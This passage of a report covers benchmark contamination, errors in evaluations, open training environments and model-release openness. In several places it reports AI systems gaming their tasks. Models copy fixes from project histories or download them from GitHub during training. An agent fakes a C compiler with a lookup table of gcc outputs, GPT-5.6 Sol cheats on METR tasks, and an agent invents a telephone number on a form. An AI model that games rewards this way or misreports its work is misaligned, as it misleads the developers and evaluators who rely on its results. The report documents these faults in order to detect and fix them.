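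The ARC Prize Foundation divides the games in ARC-AGI-3 into three sets to limit contamination. It publishes 25 games as a demonstration, uses 55 semi-private games to test companies' models, and reserves 55 fully private games for its competition, where only a few trusted partners can access them. The foundation has to send the semi-private games to the companies' servers every time it tests a model. It requires the companies to agree not to retain the games, but accepts that some information may leak over time, so it also plans to replace the whole test roughly once a year.

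Even when the test puzzles are secret, a company can have a model invent thousands of puzzles in the style of the public ones, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that something like this happened with the two earlier versions of the test, by accident or on purpose. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 used the correct number codes for the colours in ARC puzzles (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt mentioned neither the codes nor the test. This shows that ARC material was in the training data, but not how much it raised the score. For the third version, the foundation deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones.

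The foundation also compares results on the public and semi-private sets to detect leaks. This requires knowing which set is harder, but the foundation's documents conflict. The paper describes the private games as much more difficult, while according to the testing policy, the public games are harder than the semi-private ones and scores on them should be lower. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores with the official harness, 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the leaderboard, fit the paper's account. Outsiders cannot play the semi-private games to check.

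Academic researchers can generally test only on the public games, because the foundation doesn't release the others for general academic use. *Schema* (2026), which presents a method for exploring unfamiliar environments, therefore reports results on all 25 public games. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?* (2026) reports near-perfect scores on the same games. Two of the models in that study were released after the games, so their training data may have included them. The researchers removed the name of the test and the games' identifiers from the prompts, but a model could still recognise a game from its appearance. They therefore claim only that their agents had saturated the public set.

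Keeping tasks secret can also change the conditions of the test. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, reports that his system scored 76.1% on the public tasks of the previous version and 72.9% on the semi-private ones. For the semi-private run, the foundation used a mode of OpenAI's API that stores no data. This mode also disabled tool calls, so the system differed slightly from the one Land had tested in public. He names the loss of tool calls as one likely reason for the lower score, along with API faults during the run and the difficulty of unfamiliar tasks.

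### Errors in public and secret tests

More people can find mistakes in a test when it is open than when it is secret. OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that the description left open. For example, one test imported a function named "get_annotation", so a correct repair that used any other name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description never requested.

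The 59.4% figure applies only to the problems that were difficult for o3. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of all 500. The true share may be higher, because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. Auditing failures is a good way to find tests that are too strict, but tests that accept wrong solutions are more likely to belong to problems that models appear to solve.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer test built in a similar way, but withdrew the recommendation less than five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the test's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents that could run the tests and read the project's files, supervised by a researcher, judged 200 of them broken, and a separate review by five engineers per task put the number at 249. Overall, OpenAI estimates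 that about 30% of the public tasks are broken.

By then the best model passed 80.3% of the public tasks. If 30% are broken, a model that solved every sound task would reach only 70%, so at least 10 points of the top score, or about 75 tasks, came from broken ones. Some of those tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete solution passes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories. According to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, the score of Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when Cursor sealed the histories and restricted internet access. This fault lay in the software environment, so Cursor could correct it without changing any task or scorer.

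Anyone with enough time and skill could have found the errors in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, because the problem statements, tests and gold patches were public. Programmers outside OpenAI had complained about weak and incorrect tests in SWE-bench Pro from the moment OpenAI recommended it, but SWE-bench Verified had been public for eighteen months before OpenAI's audit appeared. Few people will pay six engineers to examine each problem in someone else's benchmark, although agents are making such checks cheaper.

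FrontierMath had a similar share of errors, but far fewer people could notice them. On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI released a revision that corrected 135 problems and removed 12 others, together 42% of the original 350. Of the 50 problems in Tier 4, the hardest group, Epoch corrected 12 and removed 7. Outsiders can read only 12 of the 338 problems that remain. They can inspect the prompt, the limits and the code, but they can't tell from these whether the stored answer to a secret problem is wrong. Only Epoch, the mathematicians who worked on a given problem, and OpenAI, for the problems it could see, were able to check the answers.

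### Who could see the FrontierMath problems

OpenAI's access is the most disputed part of FrontierMath's history. The company paid for the original 300 problems and owns them. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI can see the problem statements and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50. After OpenAI announced a record score for o3 on the test, The Decoder reported that most of the contributing mathematicians had believed only Epoch would use their work. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch conceded that the organisation should have pushed harder to be open about the partnership. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

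In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer argues that the 50-problem holdout set is inadequate because OpenAI would also own and see its problem statements, and Epoch would withhold only the solutions. If so, OpenAI could pay mathematicians to solve the problems, or practise on similar ones, before Epoch ran the test. The holdout would then be weaker than a set nobody at OpenAI had seen, though still better than none.

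No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained on FrontierMath, but the test is less private for OpenAI than for its competitors. OpenAI can study many of the problems, see what kind of mathematics they require and check whether a low score comes from a wrong answer key, while its competitors receive only the score.

Epoch has since built FrontierMath Erdős, a test with no answers to hide because its 68 mathematical problems were unsolved when Epoch chose them. Models have to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, so anyone can verify a success without trusting Epoch's judgement. The remaining danger is that a problem may be mistranslated into Lean, since a proof of the wrong statement would still pass the check. Epoch took 50 translations from an existing Google project and had AI produce the other 18, and it warns that errors may remain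 because its staff are not Lean experts.

Contamination begins once someone solves a problem and publishes the proof. By 29 October 2026, mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems. Epoch AI dates each solution and notes that every model it had tested by then had training data ending in June or earlier, before the first solution appeared. Later models may have been trained on the proofs. Few subjects have unsolved problems whose solutions a computer can check, so this approach cannot replace held-out sets in general.

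### Open frameworks and tests on the live internet

Organisations that need secret tasks, such as confidential questions about hacking or biology, can still run them with public software. The UK AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, a framework for building and running evaluations, under the MIT licence. An evaluation in Inspect combines a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that serves as the harness, and a scorer, and each run produces a log. Outsiders can check how Inspect counts tokens or handles a failed tool call, but they cannot check the confidential questions or a private scorer written for them.

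Publishing every part of a test run on the live internet would not be enough to let others repeat it. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an agent was asked to develop a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it lost track of where it had stored some login details. The experiment cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on developing the app and $975 on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review.

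Another team could reuse the prompt and the harness but could not reproduce Apple's reviewers or the web as it was that week. A year later, an agent might find more help online, perhaps including an account of this experiment, so a higher success rate would not show that models had improved. Kapoor and colleagues accept these limits because such tests can reveal abilities that a fixed environment misses. They recommend that evaluators release the logs, which are the only lasting record of what happened. The log of this run showed that the agent had invented a telephone number for Apple's review form, which a score of "succeeded" would have hidden. Logs of long runs can reach hundreds of millions of tokens, so the first team to read one is likely to miss things that other readers would find.

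## Evaluation environments released as training material

Developers can use an evaluation environment for reinforcement learning as well as for testing. The score that an evaluator would record in a test serves as a reward in training, and the training program uses it to adjust the model's weights. Publishing an environment therefore gives other people a way to improve models as well as measure them.

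### From a score to a reward

The earlier task of repairing a login system that accepts an empty password can be used for both evaluation and training. An evaluator can run a model on it once and record whether it passes. A developer with the model's weights can run the model on it many times and reinforce the attempts that pass. Both use the same task and tests, but the developer also needs training code and a record of the tokens the model produced.

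*Envs-FORGE* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical package for command-line tasks as a written instruction, the files the task needs, a reference solution, a set of tests and a container, which is an isolated copy of the software setting. The researchers had a language model write new packages based on existing tasks, and kept only those whose reference solution passed the package's own tests. They then trained a 35-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 on 100 packages. Its success rate rose from 40.0% to 49.2% on one test of command-line work and from 23.0% to 29.4% on another. Training on packages written in three simpler ways produced scores between 43.2% and 46.8% on the first test, so much of the gain did not depend on the new method. Writing each set of 100 packages took less than 3 million tokens, which would cost at most about $43 at Kimi K3's price for output.

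A good test task isn't always a good training task. Because a model learns nothing from tasks it always solves or always fails, Wu and colleagues aim for tasks that it solves about half the time. They estimate the value of a task from *p*, the model's expected success rate:

value = exp(−(*p* − 0.5)² / 0.08)

A task with a success rate of 50% has a value of 1, while one with a success rate of 90% has a value of 0.14. The method would probably make the second task harder, on the assumption that this lowers its success rate by 25 percentage points, to 65%, and so raises its value to 0.75. The 25-point drop is a rule of thumb. Test makers, by contrast, want some tasks that even the best models fail, and a small model would learn little from those.

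Developers have commercial reasons to keep good environments private. MiniMax built more than 100,000 environments from real GitHub projects and describes them as usable for both training and evaluation. It also built a system that can start over 5,000 isolated copies within 10 seconds. A competitor that obtained such a collection could train on it without paying to build it, and would not need to distil anyone's model. Some companies also sell tasks, and would have little left to sell if a customer published them. Xiaomi, for example, used tasks licensed from data vendors to train its MiMo-V2.6 models.

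### Prime Intellect's Environments Hub

Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-3, runs a public registry called the Environments Hub. Each environment is a Python package that users install like any other piece of Python software. As Senghaas and colleagues describe it, the package has four main parts:

- a dataset, in which each row holds one task and whatever the scorer needs, such as the correct answer or test cases
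- a procedure that runs the model through an attempt and records the result
- a rubric, which contains one or more scoring functions and combines their results
- a loading function that sets everything up.

The rubric can give each scoring function a different weight. For example, it might give 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the requested format, so a correct answer in the wrong format earns 0.9. Training and evaluation use the same procedure and rubric. Prime Intellect's training program can run evaluations between batches of training attempts, on the same servers.

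Many other training programs keep environments in folders inside their code. Outsiders who want to correct a task have to navigate the whole program, and researchers have trouble comparing two versions of an environment. On the Hub, each environment has its own version number and can specify the exact versions of other software it needs. Researchers can report which version of an environment they used, and readers can install it. Contributors can add or correct an environment without changing the training code.

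The environments Prime Intellect used for INTELLECT-3 are on the Hub, including 21,200 mathematics problems and 8,600 programming problems. Their scorers are also open to inspection. In the mathematics environment, a program compares the model's final answer with the stored one. The program rejected a noticeable share of correct answers, so Prime Intellect added a 7-billion-parameter model that checks every answer marked wrong, but not those the program accepted.

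An environment may depend on services that its package does not include. The web research environment relies on Serper, a commercial search service whose results will change over time. The programming environment ran more than 4,000 isolated containers at once on Prime Sandboxes, the company's own cloud service. A student could download the package and test a model on a few problems, but repeating the training would take similar infrastructure.

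### What Xiaomi released with MiMo-V2.6

In September 2026, Xiaomi released a set of training tasks alongside the weights of MiMo-V2.6-Pro and the smaller MiMo-V2.6-Flash. Its technical report, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), gives these approximate numbers:

| Kind of task | Tasks released | Scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 3,000 | Executable tests |
| Reproducing known security flaws | 1,000 | Fixed rules |
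| Knowledge work | 1,000 | Judging against a rubric |
| Web development | 2,000 | Visual grading |

Xiaomi reached the total of about 7,000 by counting task identifiers rather than separate environments, and several tasks can share one software setting. The company also mentions using about 1,000 music-generation tasks in a further experiment.

The security tasks show how much can depend on the scorer. The model receives a program with a known flaw and has to write an input that triggers it. Large programs can crash in dozens of ways, so a crash alone is weak evidence that the input triggered that flaw. CyberGym, an existing public benchmark, accepts an input if it crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired one. According to Xiaomi, this method rejects correct inputs when the repair was incomplete, and unrelated changes between the two versions can also alter the verdict.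 Xiaomi's scorer accepts an input only if the type of flaw and the location of the crash both match the original error report. Because CyberGym was public, Xiaomi was able to correct it with the same method before testing its own models on it. MiMo-V2.6-Pro's score of 94.0 is therefore not directly comparable with scores on the uncorrected version.

Rubrics for knowledge work are harder to reuse exactly. A program can check whether a database contains the right value, but a language model has to judge the more open-ended parts of a report. For this kind of task, Xiaomi used a version of MiMo-V2.6 as the judge when it trained its large models. The company General Reasoning, which later trained on Xiaomi's release, used GLM-5.2 instead. Two developers can therefore give different rewards even when they use the same task and written criteria.

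The release also includes a reinforcement learning program, a log of the training runs and several "mini-harnesses", whose instructions, tools and memory management can be changed independently. Xiaomi added a 9-billion-parameter model for other researchers to start from, made by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B on text generated by MiMo. It then trained this model further on the released tasks to show that they worked. This further training raised the model's score from 61.1 to 66.2 on SWE-bench Verified and from 37.1 to 52.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. In a separate experiment, Xiaomi trained the model on programming tasks with four mini-harnesses, and its scores also rose with three harnesses not used in training, including Codex and Claude Code.

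Outsiders can attempt to repeat these experiments, but not the training of the large models. Each training step for MiMo-V2.6-Pro used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each. Over 30 steps, that makes about 47,000 task selections, possibly with repeats, and 750,000 attempts, the number given in TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning* (2026). Xiaomi's list of released material does not include the full task collection, which contained requests written by its employees and the tasks licensed from vendors, or the 77.4 billion tokens used to fine-tune the small model. The company also did not release its internal benchmarks, which it used to test both the large models and the small one.

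Publishing the security tasks also makes it easier to train models to attack software. Xiaomi calls reproducing a flaw a foundational offensive skill, and training raised the small model's score on the company's internal security test from 31.3 to 47.0. Triggering a known flaw is much easier than breaking into a defended network. However, Wallace and colleagues had to assemble their own exercises when they tried to make gpt-oss better at hacking, and anyone who repeats the attempt can now also use the 1,000 published tasks.

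### Faults found by training on open environments

General Reasoning trained a model on Xiaomi's tasks within about two months of their release. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter model trained to work in teams, with one copy acting as chief executive and up to eight others as specialists. The company built most of the 147 environments it used and took the rest from public releases. Nearly all the open ones caused problems, including reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the task as intended), incomplete task descriptions and missing reference solutions.

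| Open environment | Fault reported by General Reasoning |
|---|---|
| SWE-rebench V2 | Feedback on failed attempts named the hidden tests |
| SWE-Gym | The project's recorded history contained the real repair |
| MiMo-V2.6 coding tasks | The solution was still on the project's main branch in 519 of 2,698 tasks |
| R2E-Gym | Some problems had no description |
| TMax-15K | 982 tasks lacked a reference program they needed |

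The fault in the MiMo tasks is surprising because Xiaomi had looked for this kind of leak. Xiaomi says it deleted every change recorded in the project's history after each task's starting point. It then had an agent search the environments for ways to cheat, and repeated the clean-up until the agent found none. Yet Zarov and colleagues found the solution in about a fifth of the coding tasks. Neither company explains the discrepancy. Some tasks may have asked the model to rewrite a feature the project already had, in which case the original code would be older than the task and deleting later changes would not remove it. The released copies may also have differed from the ones Xiaomi checked.

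Such faults do more damage in training than in a test. When GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks, METR could examine the attempts and recalculate the result. In training, every successful cheat makes the model more likely to cheat again. After General Reasoning removed the solutions from the recorded history in OpenSWE, another set of programming tasks, models in 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the project or its fix from GitHub instead. Those sessions earned an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others. The company responded with network rules that let a model install the software it needs but block the pages that contain the answer.

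Reading the code would not have revealed all of these problems. General Reasoning audited its environments before training, but first noticed many kinds of fault in the records of the model's attempts. It checked those records every one to three days, looking at 10,000 to 100,000 sessions each time. Few people who download an environment can examine it this thoroughly, so publication helped mainly because a company with a large training budget used the environments and then described what went wrong.

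These findings do not show that open environments are worse than closed ones. General Reasoning made 305 corrections to 114 of the 147 environments, and it had built most of the 147 itself, so many of the faults must have been its own. "Nearly all" is a summary, and the company doesn't give a fault count for each open release. It also has a commercial interest in the subject because it runs OpenReward, the platform that served the environments. Outsiders can download the MiMo tasks and look for the solutions on the main branch, but they cannot examine the tasks that Xiaomi licensed from vendors.

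Not all of the repairs are public. General Reasoning said in its November report that it planned to release corrected versions of popular open environments soon. Until it does, other developers have to make the same repairs themselves or train on tasks with known faults. Repairs can also introduce new errors, as when stricter checks blocked honest solutions in some of General Reasoning's environments.

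### Why a training set cannot also be an unseen test

One of General Reasoning's own environments shows how a model can exploit access to the test questions. The task was to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code. The model could see the programs used for scoring, and an existing compiler, gcc, was available in the same environment. One agent ran gcc on all the test programs, stored the results and had its own "compiler" look them up. The scorer renamed variables and changed the spacing to prevent this, but the lookup table still recognised all 518 altered programs. The agent scored 1,247, while the best honest attempt scored 289.

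A model trained on published tasks can score higher on them by memorising the answers. It may also learn what the tasks have in common, such as how the instructions are worded and what earns a high score. Learning these patterns is harder to separate from general ability than memorisation is, and it also helps on new tasks of the same type.

Xiaomi tested its small model on seven public benchmarks and on four internal tests with the same distribution of tasks as the training sets. Reinforcement learning raised the scores by an average of 10.2 points on the internal tests and 5.9 points on the public ones. The comparison is rough because the tests vary in difficulty, and the gain on one public benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, was as large as any on the internal tests. Even so, the public benchmarks are the better measure of how much the model improved on tasks unlike those it was trained on.

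Evaluators also can't tell which published tasks a model has already seen. General Reasoning trained its model on 30,509 of the about 2.2 million tasks in its environments, or 1.4%. The other tasks could still fairly test whether the model had memorised particular answers, but only if the company published the identifiers of the tasks it used for training.

Developers can reduce the conflict by releasing some tasks for training and holding out others of the same kind for testing. Xiaomi's internal tests serve as such a held-out set, but outsiders have to trust the resulting scores. Developers can also publish a program that generates tasks and create new ones for each test. Zarov and colleagues regard newly generated programs as the complete solution to the lookup table in the compiler task. New tasks prevent a model from memorising the questions, although developers can still train it on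 tasks from the same generator.

Published environments remain useful for comparing training methods. Researchers can train copies of the same model on the same tasks with different methods, then test the resulting models on other tasks. Wu and colleagues did this when they compared four ways of writing training packages, and Xiaomi released its small model partly to provide a common starting point for such experiments. These comparisons don't depend on keeping the training tasks secret, because everyone involved knows that the models have seen them.

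## How the four conditions vary independently, and where they are linked

Xiaomi published thousands of training tasks but kept its benchmarks secret, and OpenAI publishes the code of a harness but not the harness's main models. These choices suggest that a developer can open any one of the four components (interface, weights, code and evaluation environments) without opening another. One way to test this claim is to look, for each pair of components, for a system in which the first is open and the second closed, and for one in which the reverse is true. Four components form six pairs, which gives twelve cases. One real system is enough for each case, because the claim is about what developers can do, not how often they do it.

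### Twelve cases

Every interface is restricted under the strict definition of openness, so this test uses a looser one and counts an interface as open if any member of the public may sign up for it. "Code" can mean several programs, and the table shows which one applies.

| Pair | First open, second closed | Second open, first closed |
|---|---|---|
| Interface and weights | Kimi K3, mid-July 2026 | MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B, September 2026 |
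| Interface and code | Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 (training code) | MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B (reinforcement learning program) |
| Interface and environments | GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games, September 2026 | MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B (training tasks) |
| Weights and code | MiMo-V2-Flash, December 2025 (training code) | GPT-5.2-Codex with Codex CLI, January 2026 (harness) |
| Weights and environments | MiMo-V2.6-Pro, September 2026 (in-house benchmarks) | GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3's public games, July 2026 |
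| Code and environments | FrontierMath, June 2026 (public test code, secret problems) | GPT-5.2 on SWE-bench Verified, February 2026 (training code) |

Kimi K3 is the clearest case because the same model was first closed and then downloadable. Moonshot offered it only through its own platform from 16 July 2026, as Graham and Xu note, and published the weights on 27 July. Until then, customers could use K3, but nobody outside the company could run it. According to Scientific American, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after the launch because demand had exceeded its computing capacity.

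Systems with a closed interface are the hardest to find, since most developers earn money from a model by selling access to it. The 9-billion-parameter model that Xiaomi made for other researchers is an example of all three of these cases. Xiaomi published its weights, the reinforcement learning program and the training tasks, but TuttoAndroid's *Xiaomi apre a tutti MiMo-V2.6* (2026), which lists the services that offer the new models, names only the larger Pro and Flash.

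Xiaomi's earlier MiMo-V2-Flash has open weights but no published training code. The *MiMo* entry in the European Open Source AI Index, a public database of what developers release, confirms that the weights are on Hugging Face under the MIT licence. The index found no code in the model's repository, only information about the technical report.

Examples of the reverse case, open code with closed weights, are easy to find among harnesses, such as Codex CLI, but much harder to find for training code. No leading developer appears to have published everything needed to train a model except the weights. Withholding only the weights would have little point, because anyone with enough money could then train a nearly equivalent model.

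Another organisation often makes the environment used to test a model, which complicates these cases. OpenAI controls its weights and the ARC Prize Foundation controls ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games, so the decisions to publish them are independent simply because different people make them. Xiaomi is a better test of whether open weights and open environments vary independently, because it controls both its models and its environments. It released the weights of MiMo-V2.6-Pro but not the benchmarks it had built to test the model.

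Four components that are each either open or closed can combine in sixteen ways, and some of these combinations might never occur even if all twelve cases do. For example, if a rule forced every developer to open an even number of components, all twelve cases could still occur, but only eight of the sixteen combinations would be possible. Complete profiles, which cover all four components, show which combinations developers choose.

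### Seven openness profiles

The table below profiles seven systems in late 2026. Every interface would count as "restricted", so the interface column instead shows who may offer one. The last column covers only tasks the developer released with the model, because outside tests such as FrontierMath have their own profiles.

| System | Who may offer an interface | Weights | Deployment code | Training code | Training data | Tasks released with the model |
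|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI and companies it permits | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed | None known |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic and companies it permits | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed | None known |
| Kimi K3 | Anyone, but larger hosts need Moonshot's agreement | Restricted: Kimi K3 License | Open | Mostly closed | Closed | None known |
| gpt-oss-120b | Anyone | Open: Apache 2.0 | Open | Closed | Closed | None known |
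| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Anyone | Open: MIT | Open | Open for reinforcement learning only | Closed, apart from the released tasks | About 7,000 open, in-house benchmarks closed |
| INTELLECT-3 | Anyone | Open | Open | Open, except for the base model | Open, except for the base model | Open: environments used in training |
| Olmo 3 (32 billion parameters) | Anyone | Open: Apache 2.0 | Open | Open | Open | Open: test suite |

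The French technology site Clubic lists GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 among the models available only through a service, and puts Ai2's Olmo at the opposite extreme. Kimi K3 can be downloaded, but Moonshot has not released the complete training data or every part of the training process, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*.

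The rows look almost ordered by openness, with each system at least as open as the one above it. This order comes from the developers' choices and the selection of columns, so it does not show that AI systems belong on a single scale from closed to open. A column for harnesses would break the order, because OpenAI publishes the code of Codex CLI, while Anthropic reserved all rights to Claude Code when it released the program. Nobel and colleagues reject the single scale in favour of a matrix of components.

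Higher-performing models also tend to have closed weights. In a ranking from the model catalogue QuelleIA, which Clubic cites, the top fifteen models all had closed weights, and the best open-weight model, a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, came sixteenth. Yet 131 of the 255 ranked language models, about 51%, had open weights in the catalogue's looser sense, which includes any model that people can download and run. A buyer who wants the highest score may therefore have to accept closed weights, although nothing technical prevents a developer from publishing its best model's weights.

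A model's openness profile is hard to predict from the company that released it. According to Clubic, Google keeps Gemini 4 Carbon closed but publishes the weights of Gemma 4 31B, and Alibaba keeps Qwen 3.8 Max closed but publishes the weights of Qwen 3.8 27B. Licences can differ even within one model family. NVIDIA, for example, uses three for its Nemotron models.

### How Meta changed its profile

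Meta has published the weights of its main models, withheld them and published them again within four years. It released the Llama models, from the first in 2023 to Llama 4, under its own licences. The Llama licence requires companies with more than a set number of monthly users to get a separate agreement, so the Open Source Initiative objected when Meta described the models as open source.

In April 2026 Meta introduced Muse Spark and kept its weights closed. In *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*, Constellation Research interprets this as part of an effort to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. It attributes Meta's later return to open weights to the rising cost of running models and to business customers who want more control over the models they use. These are an outside analyst firm's explanations, and Meta may have had other reasons.

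Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters, on 10 August 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no threshold for large companies. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, welcomed the licence as an improvement on the old Llama licences. Glimmer's licence was therefore more open than that of any Llama model, but Glimmer was much smaller than Meta's best model, which remained closed.

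On 15 October Meta published a much larger model, Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reports that it can run on two Apple Mac Studio computers. Each can have up to 512 gigabytes of memory, for a total of 1,024. The weights fit at one byte per parameter (816 gigabytes) but not at two (1,632 gigabytes). A small company could therefore run this model in its own office, which is hardly practical with Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes.

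Muse Spark Open, the larger model, came with a stricter licence than Glimmer's. According to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, a business whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $20 million in 12 months must sign an agreement with Meta before it offers the model through an API. Meta's weights are open for Glimmer, restricted for Muse Spark Open and closed for other models in the Muse Spark line, so "Meta is open again" is only partly true.

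Graham and Xu recall that Moonshot, by contrast, began with a closed model, the first Kimi, which attracted so little interest that the company decided to publish the weights of later generations. This brought Moonshot users and attention, including in the United States, where hardly anyone had heard of it. With K3's licence, Moonshot is trying to keep that advantage while earning money from the companies that host the model.

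### Links between the components

The components are generally independent, except that weights are of little use without deployment code. A skilled outsider could write that code from a detailed description of the model, but most users would have to wait for someone to do so.

Developers therefore put considerable effort into this software. Xiaomi worked with chip manufacturers and the makers of deployment programs to adapt those programs to MiMo-V2.5. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that several programs, including llama.cpp and vLLM, could run Glimmer from the first day. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* lists six programs that can run Muse Spark Open.

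Anyone who has both the weights and the deployment code can set up an interface. Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026) gives a single command that starts a server on the user's computer. The server accepts requests in OpenAI's format, and the card shows how to connect a harness called Hermes to it. A hosting company can do the same on larger machines and charge for access, even if the developer never offered an interface. Mint lists seven platforms that provide Muse Spark Open, including Groq and Together AI.

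A developer can use the licence to limit this effect. Between July and October 2026, Moonshot, Meta and the French company Mistral each released a large model whose licence treats hosting differently from other uses. Mistral published a preview of Mistral Large 4 on 6 October and the weights on 29 October. Clubic reports that companies may use the model, modify it and sell products based on it, but need a commercial licence from Mistral to provide it as a service. All three developers gave up control over private use but tried to keep some control over public interfaces.

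Moonshot can enforce this control only through contracts and the courts, because nothing in the files stops a company from hosting the model. Graham and Xu warn that the new licence also exposes Moonshot to American restrictions, because US cloud companies now need a commercial relationship with the company to host K3. A permissive licence such as MIT would have let them host the model without dealing with Moonshot.

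Anyone can download the tasks and scorer of an open evaluation environment, but outsiders can test only models that they can query or whose weights they have. TechNode's *Xiaomi livestreams MiMo-V2.6 reinforcement-learning runs* (2026) reported on 18 September that Xiaomi was showing the training of MiMo-V2.6 Pro and Flash on a public page before releasing either model. Viewers could follow the measurements but couldn't give the models tasks. By 22 September, they could run their own tests through an API or by downloading the weights.

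Training a model in an environment requires more access than testing it there, because reinforcement learning changes the weights. An outsider needs either a copy of the weights or a provider that offers reinforcement learning as a service. Xiaomi's 7,000 tasks are therefore more useful to someone who has an open-weight model than to a customer of GPT-6 Astra.

An interface also reveals something about closed weights. Researchers have recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models through an API, and competitors can copy a model's abilities through distillation. Meta distilled its own closed model, Muse Spark, to make Muse Glimmer. The business news site Verdict reports that Glimmer's first phase of training relied on "logit distillation" from Muse Spark. Logits are the scores behind a model's token probabilities. Meta could read all of Muse Spark's logits, but an API customer cannot. Glimmer's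 open weights therefore contain part of what Muse Spark had learned, although nobody can calculate Muse Spark's weights from them.

Outsiders who distil a model through its interface have less information, but the developer has no say in how they use the result. Anthropic and US officials accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 partly this way. If they are right, abilities that Anthropic offered only through an interface are now in weights that anyone can download. Moonshot had not publicly responded when Digital Trends reported the accusation.

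Developers can therefore decide about each of the four components separately, but a decision about one has effects on others. A company that publishes weights under a permissive licence also lets others offer interfaces to the model. A company that offers only an interface still lets customers collect material to train a competing model, and one that publishes a test makes it easier for others to train on it. A profile records the developer's decisions, and the links between components show what further uses those decisions allow.

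### The argument that only weights matter

These links might lead someone to conclude that the weights are the only component worth counting and that the other entries in a profile are minor details. Once a developer publishes the weights, other people can write the deployment code, set up interfaces, run public tests and fine-tune the model. The developer can't undo any of this, whereas it can quickly close its own interface.

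The argument is sound for control and permanence. A developer whose licence allows it to withdraw permission still cannot recover the copies that people have downloaded. According to Clubic, Google reserves the right to end a user's access in its licence for the Gemma 3 models. Google could use that clause against a company that operates publicly and wants to obey the law, but it would have no practical effect on someone who keeps a copy on a private computer and ignores the notice. The weights are therefore the most important entry for a government worried about misuse or a business worried about losing its supplier.

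Developers cannot recall published code any more than they can recall published weights, and evaluators cannot make a held-out test set secret again after publishing it. If Epoch AI published FrontierMath's secret problems, readers could suspect contamination in every later score.

The argument also fails when someone wants to know how a model was made. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that Xiaomi trained the Pro model on 30 trillion tokens before reinforcement learning, with 27 trillion in a text-only stage and 3 trillion in a stage that added images, video and audio. The report describes the text only in broad categories, such as public web pages, books, academic papers and code. An author cannot tell from these categories whether Xiaomi used her book, and the weights would help her only if the model reproduced a passage. She could search for the book in Olmo 3's training data.

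Checking a published score requires the right evaluation environment. Weights alone are not enough, and they are not always necessary. Xiaomi reports that reinforcement learning raised MiMo-V2.6-Pro's score on DeepSWE, a public programming test, from 58.4 to 72.6. Someone with the weights, the test and suitable hardware can check the 72.6 if they use the same harness and settings. To check the 58.4, they would also need the model from before reinforcement learning, which is not on Xiaomi's list of released materials. They cannot check the company's results on MiMo Visual Coding because that benchmark is private.

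By contrast, OpenAI has never published the weights of GPT-5.6 Sol, but anyone with an API account could repeat the company's experiment with the harness settings on ARC-AGI-3's public games, provided the API still served the same model. An outsider can therefore check this result more easily than an open-weights model's score on a private benchmark.

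## Which kinds of access each purpose requires

Whether a developer has released enough of a model depends on what someone wants to do with it. A person who drafts letters with a model needs only an interface, while a safety auditor may need records that no developer publishes.

### Using, adapting and keeping a model

Everyday use requires a way to send the model text and read its replies. A public interface provides this, as do weights and deployment code on a large enough computer. Most people choose the interface. In *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (2025), Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of global policy, asked an audience how many had used a language model through a text box and how many had hosted one, and far fewer had hosted one. Users need the weights when their data must not leave the building.

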